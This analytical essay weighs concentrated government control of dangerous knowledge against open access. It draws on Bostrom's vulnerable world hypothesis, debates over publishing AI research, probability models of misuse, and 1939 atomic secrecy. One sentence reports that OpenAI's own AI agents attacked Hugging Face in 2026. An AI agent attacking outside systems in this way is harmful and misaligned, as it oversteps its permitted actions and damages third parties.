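# Government control of dangerous knowledge and the risk of catastrophe from a malicious actor

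## The question and the main arguments

Dangerous knowledge is information, or a working capability built on it, that lets its holder cause mass harm. Examples include weapon designs, methods for altering pathogens, unrepaired flaws in widely used software, and the weights of AI models (the files of numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computing power can run). Governments have tried to keep some of this knowledge to themselves since the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Under concentrated control, one government or a few decide who may hold the knowledge, in order to keep it from malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that intend mass harm. It is hard to say whether this works, partly because a malicious actor can be someone with authorised access or the government itself.

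The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) challenges the idea of controlling dangerous knowledge with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. In this scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, works this out and realizes he must keep it secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, but telling them would spread the knowledge he wants to contain.

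Bostrom imagines that Szilard persuades Einstein and President Roosevelt, and that the US government has the political will to ban nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. The ban fails because the secret gets out. Some of the physics students who have lost their field guess the reason for the ban, a disgruntled employee at a government laboratory talks, and spies carry the secret abroad, where other scientists would eventually have discovered it anyway. The government can try to control the materials instead, but then it has to confiscate glass and batteries everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed before the ban takes hold, and the state enforces it with paid informants, police raids and executions on the spot.

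From this he draws a general hypothesis. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
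2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says that nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false.

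The more a weapon can destroy in a single use, the harder it must be to make if civilisation is to survive. If five semi-skilled people could make one small, bulky nuclear device in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would last a few years. Controls that stop nearly every attempt would be adequate against the bomb but nearly worthless against the pathogen. He also thinks there are people who would try. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. Bostrom attributes much of that to the luck that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

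### One holder, several holders, or everyone

Arguments about control often fail to distinguish three arrangements. In a monopoly, only one government has the capability, as the United States did with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. With several holders, a few governments have the capability, and each can act without the others' permission. They may be allies, who can respond to an attack together, or rivals, who watch one another closely but also race one another. Under open access, anyone can have the capability, as when a paper is published or a developer posts an AI model's weights.

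Control of dangerous knowledge is concentrated whether one government or a small group holds it, as long as the holders decide who else gets access. Showing that open access would be disastrous therefore does not show that one government should have a monopoly, because a small group could hold the knowledge instead. For the same reason, the abuses of a monopoly do not show that access should be open.

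The arrangements also fail in different ways. The risk from insiders, people with authorised access who leak, sell or misuse what they hold, grows with each new holder because each brings more employees. But state misuse, a government's use of the capability against other states or its own people, is hardest to check when there is only one holder.

### The counter-coalition argument

One argument for letting governments keep dangerous capabilities rather than try to destroy them is that somebody has to be able to respond to misuse. A counter-coalition is a group of well-resourced actors that hold the same dangerous capability and use it to punish or block misuse, or to repair the damage. It can also deter attacks in two ways. Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening the attacker with harm that outweighs the gain. It depends on attribution, which is finding out who carried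 out an attack or who supplied the means, because people who don't expect to be identified have little reason to fear punishment. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it likely to fail. Fixing vulnerable computers or vaccinating a population does this regardless of who the attacker is.

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some knowledge lets a small actor do mass harm.
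2. Nobody can keep that knowledge from everyone for ever.
3. An actor without the capability can neither threaten nor defend against an actor who has it.
4. Only well-resourced actors can hold the capability safely and act on it.
5. So well-resourced actors should hold it.

"Easy nukes" suggests only that the claim about small actors could be true. Building a weapon usually takes more than a recipe. It also takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can't get from written instructions. Ben_N (2026), in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, worries that AI models may lower that barrier, but finds none of the public evidence decisive. He cites a laboratory trial in which AI help had no significant effect on whether people completed the core tasks from start to finish.

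The claim that secrets get out is stronger. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover whatever one group suppresses. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and a stopgap could still help with that. A few years of secrecy could give a vaccine, for example, a chance to arrive before the pathogen.

The weak point is the claim that only an actor with the capability can threaten or defend, which is true of only some threats. A government without a pathogen of its own can still punish a group that releases one, because once it finds the group, ordinary police or soldiers are enough. A nuclear arsenal does not stop an incoming nuclear bomb, and Bostrom allows that there may never be a technology that does. For biology, the claim depends on whether defenders need threat characterisation, the practice of making or studying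 a weapon to learn how to defend against it. If they can develop good vaccines and masks without it, they do not need to hold the weapon. The claim fits software best, because somebody has to know about a flaw to repair it, and an attacker can use much the same knowledge to exploit it.

Punishment also fails to deter people who do not care what happens to them afterwards, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that because of them, deterrence would be inadequate for a destructive enough technology even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over eight thousand people in a world population of about eight billion. Most of them will never have the means to act, but a counter-coalition has to rely on denial against those who do. Punishment is a much stronger deterrent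 against a government, which has cities and a future to lose.

Even if every premise holds, the premises do not justify a monopoly. If an actor without the capability can neither threaten nor defend against one who has it, then nobody can threaten or defend against a sole holder. A monopoly therefore leaves no coalition able to counter a malicious actor who is the holder, or a faction or insider who has obtained the holder's stock. And if the knowledge will eventually get out, the monopoly will end, perhaps at a bad moment and with a bad second holder. The premises better support having several independent, well-resourced holders, but they do not support open access unless one drops the claim that only well-resourced actors are safe.

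A defender of monopoly can reply that, with strong enough policing, the knowledge might never leak to a second holder, so no counter-coalition would be necessary. Bostrom sketches something close to this, in which a global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons while keeping its own arsenal as a buffer against cheats. Considering only his hypothesis, he says, a single dominant superpower that could impose order in an emergency would be enough in theory. He also warns that such an arrangement has a "single point of failure". If a bad enough ideology or special interest captured it, the new rulers might never permit anyone to try an alternative.

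Having several holders of a dangerous technology creates a risk even if none of them is malicious. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets whichever side strikes first suffer relatively little damage. Two governments that would both prefer peace could then go to war out of fear of each other. Many nuclear strategists think the superpowers escaped the worst of this danger in the mid-1960s, when each acquired forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. The case for several holders therefore needs a premise missing from the list above, that each holder could do the same, which is not guaranteed for a new technology.

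### The controlling state as the source of the catastrophe

Maxwell Tabarrok, an essayist who defends open societies and rapid technological progress, argues against Bostrom that a global surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely. He sets aside the usual objections to a police state, such as the loss of liberty.

Tabarrok argues that many of the deadliest events in history were governments killing people, wrecking economies or causing famines within their own borders. None quite reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, but Tabarrok thinks they come closer than anything else so far. He also argues that a state whose task is to prevent catastrophe for ever must stay in power for ever, so it has reason to hunt down dissent and to hold back any invention, even a harmless one, that might shift power to somebody else. It also has reason to develop dangerous technology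 itself, since it needs weapons to suppress a breakaway region and AI to watch everyone, and it will want to stay ahead of its subjects in both. Finally, governments may lack the will to solve a problem even when they have the power. Those that could end subsidies for fossil fuels and wasteful farming mostly go on paying them.

The other argument against government control is that it makes errors harder to correct. Tabarrok argues that when one government steers all research in a field, its mistakes are likely to last because nobody outside is free to work on the remedy. Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders cannot correct errors they cannot see. Bostrom gives an example, though he uses it to make a point about accidents. In 1954 the United States planned a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, as a secret experiment. Its scientists expected a yield of six megatons, with a range of four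 to eight, but the actual yield was fifteen. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside reviewers might also have missed the mistake, but secrecy prevented them from checking. Ben_N sees a similar danger in AI if a company uses a model internally while withholding it from the public, because society then gets less warning and less scrutiny.

Tabarrok's argument applies only partly to a government that merely classifies a weapon design, because his target is a world state that watches everyone, and most of the powers he fears come from that surveillance. Guarding a few kilograms of rare metal requires far less surveillance than guarding an idea that any student could have. He accepts something like this himself, granting that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and that somewhat more policing of risky technologies might bring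 gains with little downside.

Readers of Tabarrok's essay objected, with some justification, that he overstates what Bostrom recommends. Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer a considerable reason in their favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he also lists despotism and enforced conformity among the dangers, and he declines to judge the overall balance. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom's policy summary says a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in everyone's hands "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The summary does say this, but it is describing what full protection would require, and Bostrom leaves open whether the protection would justify the surveillance. The objection corrects a misreading but does not affect Tabarrok's main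 argument, which concerns what such a state would do once it existed.

Tabarrok's own remedy is faster and more open research. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Tabarrok replies that black balls have antidotes. Cheap vaccines or better protective masks might defeat an engineered virus. If researchers draw one ball at a time, they are safe only when the antidote comes out first. If they draw two at once, they are also safe when both come out together. Faster research also shortens the wait for any antidote that comes late. Restrictions tend to bind the wrong people. A ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium would stop companies that want to generate electricity but do little to stop North Korea.

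Discovering an antidote protects no one until it is deployed. An attacker may need to use a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach people everywhere and keep reaching them. Even if the weapon and the antidote were discovered on the same day, the result could be disaster if the weapon takes a month to make and the antidote takes five years to distribute. Tabarrok responded by defining an antidote by its relative cost, so that a virus costing five dollars per infection might call for a vaccine costing one dollar per dose. The argument works under that definition, but only by assuming the point in dispute, that protection will be cheap enough and quick enough.

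The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post of November 2018, that Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance on the ground that people already know them. Hanson thinks anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future should look as hard for unfamiliar harms. He also doubts that the danger from small actors is growing. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, planes and hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though plenty of people in technology circles believed it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could two thousand years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend in damage by small actors and not found one. Sandberg observed that the heavier weapons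 need large support teams.

This counts against the view that the world is already sliding towards "easy nukes". It counts for less against the hypothesis itself, which concerns a technology that nobody has discovered yet, because we would expect a flat trend until the discovery whether or not the hypothesis is true. Hanson's remaining worry is that policy based on extreme and unlikely scenarios will go wrong, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. He suspects this because an extreme scenario that favours more governance can be set against an equally extreme one that favours less. That seems right as a warning against using a thought experiment to justify a world state, but it does not help an official decide what to do with an actual pathogen or model.

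### The 2015 exchange over open AI

The same dispute had already arisen over AI. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, then planning a new laboratory, told Elon Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because the systems would act as checks and balances on each other. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

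OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its announcement now reads that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, quoted the phrase as ending "as is possible safely", a qualification that matters a good deal to this argument.

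Levy asked whether an open laboratory would empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single overwhelming AI in the wrong hands, with nothing to counteract it. His reply keeps the counter-coalition argument's premise that defenders need the same capability as attackers, but drops its condition that only well-resourced actors should have it.

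The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a group of prominent people in the 1920s who fear that one nation could monopolise uranium and rule the world. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from car parts, but a small mistake in assembly blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household, and the world ends within a week. Alexander argued that open publication lets the most careless person decide when a technology is used. In his example, Dr. Good works out how to build a powerful AI but holds off in order to test it, while Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and turns the AI on.

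Most of Alexander's fear concerned accidents. He thought that a Dr. Evil who could control a superintelligent AI would almost be good news, because he doubted that anyone could. His reply therefore addresses the founders' claim about misuse only indirectly, through an argument about how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, he argued, governments will notice anyone who grows too powerful and step in, so open access solves a problem that barely exists. If progress is fast enough for an AI user to overpower the US military before it can react, then Dr. Evil is a real threat and nobody should give him research. Alexander was fairly relaxed about monopoly because, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States had mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had the bomb, but the behavior of one government over four years is weak evidence for his view.

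Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander by calling for public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need a lot of computing power. If so, the plans alone would not give Dr. Amoral a working machine, nor would they give ordinary people much of a counterweight. Ben_N makes a similar point about people who have open weights but cannot afford to run them at scale. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves and that many were, in her view, rightly afraid of concentrated power.

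Not all of OpenAI's leaders took "open" as a promise to publish. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever expected the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the results, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

OpenAI has since restricted access to its strongest models. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that in September 2026 the company kept the full hacking abilities of its model Astra for a limited group of testers while preparing a broad release of the rest. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, linked this caution to an attack that summer by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI released a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, only to vetted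 security customers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, it helped OpenAI's researchers develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, though independent verification of the company's results is limited. Security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco use the model to find flaws before attackers do.

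That coalition of defenders is small, and a company chose its members. Ben_N, who favours giving defenders early access, concedes that an insider or someone with a stolen account could use such a programme for attacks. Restricting everyone else's access also hinders legitimate security work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to the public in November 2026 with tighter limits on hacking requests, the company acknowledged that the limits obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws. It also acknowledged that the new models are less useful than the previous one even for the security work it permits.

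## How the number of people with access changes the risk

OpenAI lets only vetted security teams use its hacking model in the hope that fewer holders will mean fewer misuses. The basic argument for this is a short calculation. Suppose n people hold some dangerous knowledge, each has the same chance p of misusing it in a given year, and none of them influences the others. The chance that one holder behaves is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them behave is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one misuses the knowledge is therefore

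1 − (1 − p)^n

If n people hold the knowledge and each independently has a probability p of misusing it, the probability that at least one of them does is close to n × p, as long as n × p is small. Doubling the number of holders then roughly doubles the risk.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the knowledge in any given year. If 10,000 people have access, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is about 1 per cent a year, or 39 per cent over fifty years. If 100 people have access, the chance is about 0.01 per cent a year, or 0.5 per cent over fifty years.

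Suppose that one government controls the knowledge, gives 100 people access, and has a yearly chance q of causing the catastrophe itself. The total risk under control is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^100. This equals the risk with 10,000 holders when 1 − q = (1 − p)^9,900, which makes q about 0.985 per cent. Control reduces the risk only if q is below that figure. Strictly, q should include only the chance that control adds, because a government could also misuse knowledge that everyone has.

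A government at the threshold would have about a two-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe within fifty years. Few people would put the risk from a stable democracy that high, so concentration looks attractive on these numbers. But the threshold depends on p, and if p is one in a hundred million, a yearly q of one in ten thousand is enough to cancel the benefit.

A lone attacker and a state may also kill very different numbers of people. Multiplying the threshold by the ratio of the lone attacker's expected death toll to the state's accounts for this. Concentration then stops helping at a q of about 0.1 per cent a year if a state would kill ten times as many people as a lone attacker, and at nearly 10 per cent if it would kill a tenth as many. The first case seems more likely for most weapons, because states have stockpiles and armies. The gap is smaller for a pathogen that spreads by itself,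 since a single release might do as much harm whoever is responsible.

### Excluding attackers also excludes defenders

Some attempts at misuse fail, partly because people outside government have repaired the flaw or developed the vaccine, but the calculation so far counts every attempt as a catastrophe. Excluding 9,900 people also excludes the defenders among them, so the chance that an attempt succeeds, s, may rise as n falls. With s included, the yearly risk is roughly n × p × s, plus q.

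Suppose, to favour openness as much as possible, that the 100 official holders never stop an attack. If q is zero, open access is safer only if its defenders stop more than 99 per cent of attempts, to offset a hundredfold increase in possible attackers. If q is 0.5 per cent, they need to stop only about half. In this example, modest distrust of the state helps the case for openness more than an excellent defence does.

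Open access helps defenders more with some kinds of knowledge than with others. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication matters most to those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Defenders benefit if the publication tells them something new, if it leads more people to work on a remedy, and if a remedy exists that they can get to everyone who needs it.

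Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, automatic updates deliver it, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Publishing a flaw in locks is riskier because locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering is the most dangerous of the three to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without making either safer, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help a country protect its people from attack. The risk from publishing research on pathogens varies, because scientists can make vaccines against some viruses but have failed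 with others, such as HIV.

Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument should not count, and that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

For AI, they tentatively concluded that publication would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which are much harder to fix than code. They were writing soon after the 2019 release of the text generator GPT-2. Their reason applies less to the 2026 models that find software flaws, because a defender who learns of a flaw can fix it, although somebody still has to write each fix and get people to install it.

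The balance also shifts with the effort on each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model attackers and defenders who search the same program for flaws, independently and at random. If the program has N flaws, and the attackers find A of them and the defenders find D, the attackers are left with an average of A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defenders missed. In a program with ten flaws, the attackers are left with an average of 1.6 if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0.9 if each finds nine.

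More effort on both sides helps attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but it helps defenders later, once the defenders have found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern from a model of ground invasion, in which defenders leave gaps in a border until they have enough forces to cover it. They doubt that missile defence works this way. Their software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is rarely true of a program in active use. Defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws.

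In this model, giving everyone a weak flaw-finding tool can be worse than giving it to no one. If the tool found almost every flaw, giving it to everyone would do little harm, provided that defenders repaired the flaws they found. Giving the tool only to defenders is better than giving it to everyone or to no one, for as long as they can keep it from attackers.

### Well-meaning holders

Limiting access to a small group also reduces the danger from people who mean no harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think that publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, which is enough to make it public despite the others' judgment.

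In their model, each holder estimates the value of disclosure with some random error, and discloses if the estimate is positive. When disclosure is in fact harmful, each holder has a chance p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, and the chance that at least one does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. But here p can be much larger than the chance that a holder is malicious. In one of their examples, the true value of disclosure is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then discloses about 16 per cent of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one discloses is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, but the group is biased towards disclosure because the most optimistic holder decides.

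This makes the earlier comparison less stable than it looked. A hundred vetted people may include nobody who would kill, but still include someone who publishes the knowledge for the public good and so gives 10,000 people access to it. Vetting for malice does not catch that person, who may be the most conscientious of the hundred.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, raise the standard their own estimate has to meet before they act, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until a conference the following February could settle on guidelines. Deferring to national law is less reliable,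 because if several countries hold the knowledge, the most optimistic one decides for the rest.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block an action. If a few governments shared control of a pathogen and released protective research only by unanimous consent, they would withhold too much of that research, because the most pessimistic government would decide.

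The paper raises a serious objection to its own principle with the case of Daniel Ellsberg. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against him. The paper also admits that history does not clearly favour conformity, and a reply, *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this admission. The original paper answers that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. Neither answer helps much with secret government programmes, where the pressure to conform is still strong and a leak may be the only way for outsiders to learn of state misuse. Pressure against leaks lowers the risk from n but may raise q.

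### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the many-holders formula over time. Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, asked whether biotechnology could explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He supposes that E people, groups or states can each end civilisation, and that each has a yearly chance P of doing so. The chance that civilisation survives y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For the invented example above, the median is about 70 years with 10,000 holders and about 7,000 years with 100.

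For nuclear weapons, Sotos sets E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biology, he estimates how many people could use some future genetic technique by counting the names on scientific papers indexed under "genetic techniques" over eight years. There were about 1.56 million, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He thinks a few innovations could bring E to 10,000. At a P of one in ten million, civilisation would then have a 1 per cent chance of ending within about ten years. He also imagines a future in which a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. If each of them could end civilisation, keeping the risk to 1 per cent over ten years would require a P below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature. If E also grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival of 600 years falls to about 190.

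Sotos concludes that, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology, human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, which is much too confident. The 180,000 authors he counts have relevant skills, but he admits that far fewer people actually engineer organisms, and the technique that would make these authors dangerous is hypothetical. In his model, every attack succeeds completely, and defences matter only if they reduce E, the number of people able to attack. The biggest problem is that he assumes P, the probability that each of them attacks in a given year, rather than measuring it. If all 180,000 authors could end civilisation, the median survival time would be under four years with P at one in a million, but almost 4,000 years with P at one in a billion.

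### How many people want mass destruction?

The formula treats holders as independent, but people who plan mass murder often belong to the same group. If 10,000 holders formed 100 groups that each acted as one, the chance of an attack would be close to that for 100 independent people, though each attack would involve more people. Some holders also seek out the knowledge themselves. Somebody who learns a skill in order to misuse it has a p close to one, and Sotos notes that a single person with a P of one reduces the survival time to zero. This favors vetting, because good vetting lowers the average p as well as n.

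If all holders have the same p but nobody knows its value, the risk is lower than the average p would suggest. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that p is one in 100,000 and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero. If p were known to be the average, one in a million, the risk from 10,000 holders over fifty years would be 39 per cent. Here it is about 10 per cent, because p is probably zero, in which case nobody ever attacks. Sotos says that replacing his single value of P with a range around the same average always shortens the expected survival time. This is right if the holders differ from one another, but wrong if they share the same unknown p.

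The chance p that a given person misuses the knowledge in a given year is hard to estimate from experience. If 10,000 people held the knowledge for ten years and none misused it, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit would rule out only values of p above about three in 100,000. Ruling out values above one in a million would take 300 years without misuse among the same number of people.

Estimates of how many people could cause a catastrophe are easier to find than estimates of how many would want to. The biologist Esvelt (2021) told a US House committee that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands soon might. His later paper, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, put the number at tens of thousands of skilled people within a decade. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation if they could, which would mean thousands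 of people worldwide. At a rate of one in a million, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that a group of 30,000 skilled people includes even one such person. The danger is much greater if destructive people seek out the skill, or if AI gives it to millions.

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare and weak mainly because the technology was difficult, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available. That may be right, but the small number of attacks is equally consistent with hardly anyone wanting to carry one out. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

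Others think the debate concentrates too much on individuals. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, who argue that attention to the "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. In an earlier paper, *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which the attacker must complete. They find that the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

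Suppose, for illustration, that a state completes each step of an attack with a probability of 90 per cent and an amateur with 10 per cent, and that there are a thousand amateurs for every state. If the attack has five steps, a state is about sixty times as likely as all the amateurs together to be the source. If it has one step, the amateurs together are over a hundred times as likely as the state. Concentrated control therefore does most good when the remaining steps are few and easy. When they are many and hard, the main danger comes from states, the same kind of actor that would control the knowledge.

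Control might also change people's motives. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule produces some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so surveillance meant to stop them could create more of them. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens. To cancel the benefit of control in the example above, the effect would also have to make the 100 remaining holders about a hundred times as likely to misuse what they know. Most of the people whom surveillance embitters are outsiders, who have no access and do not count in n until the knowledge leaks.

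## Atomic secrecy in the United States, 1939 to 1979

Physicists tried to keep the science behind the atomic bomb secret before any government did. Bostrom imagines Leo Szilard guarding the secret of "easy nukes", and Szilard faced a real version of that problem in the 1930s. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that most people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

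In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. This process, fission, could sustain a chain reaction if each split released enough new neutrons to cause another. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming that the chain reaction would happen and preparing for it.

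On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on fission. He said he would cable if they agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists, who had found the same thing, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publishing them.

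At the end of March one of Szilard's friends cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, as did a group in Washington working on the same problem.

Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the funding for nuclear power research. Even if everyone complied, copies passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American press report had also led the French to think the Washington group had already announced the key result. The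 only explanation in the official history of the bomb project, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, is that Joliot apparently objected to a single letter in the *Physical Review*.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thinks Szilard's plan for secrecy nearly succeeded. That may be generous, because Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr shared Joliot's doubt that secrecy could work, and German chemists had discovered fission. The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, since one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. But Joliot refused because he expected somebody else to publish and did not want to come second, not simply because he was more optimistic than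 the others about the effects of publishing.

### The silence of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists mostly carried on. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

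Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The case is the best evidence that the physicists' silence held Germany back, though only by leaving uncorrected an error the Germans had made themselves. Even with a working reactor, they would have needed to build a large new industry under heavy bombing to make a bomb. The silence also kept the correct result from French scientists who had fled to England and the British who followed their lead. They too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and they were trying to get the bomb before Hitler did.

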